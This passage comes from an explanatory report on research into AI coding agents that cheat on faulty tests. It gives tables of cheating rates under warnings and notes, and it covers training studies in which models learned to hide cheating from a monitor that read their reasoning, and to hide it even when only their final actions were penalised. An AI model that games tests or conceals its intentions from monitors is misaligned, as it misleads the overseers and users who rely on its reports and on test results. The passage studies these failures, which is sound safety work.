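Vaid also tried several small changes to what agents read. The table gives the share that cheated without and with each change.

| Change | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note admitting that the test is faulty | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| The same note | gpt-5.6-terra | 61% | 32% |
| The same note | gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |
| A statement that teammates' work is for information only | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
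| One warning from an honest teammate | gpt-5.6-luna | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings | gpt-5.6-luna | 76% | 3% |

The warnings named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. How well they worked depended on when and where agents saw them. In the last two rows, the cheat had no label. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if it had not. An honest agent's note about the faulty test made almost no difference when Vaid put it in the record of submitted work instead of the team chat.

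Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. No one has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would also help.

### Changed training

Instructions not to cheat have to work in every new task, so developers would prefer to train models not to cheat at all. The obvious method is to penalise cheating during training, but this can teach a model to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions.

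Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not stop it from learning to hide cheating. Vaid, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models learned to conceal cheating even when training penalised only their final actions, and that the concealment carried over to new tasks. A developer who detects fewer cheats after training therefore cannot tell from that number alone whether the model has become more honest or harder to catch.

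Claude Opus 5.5 is a more encouraging case because it reported the faulty test, which is stronger evidence than a lack of detected cheating. Vaid suggests differences in training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model and did not vary how it was trained.
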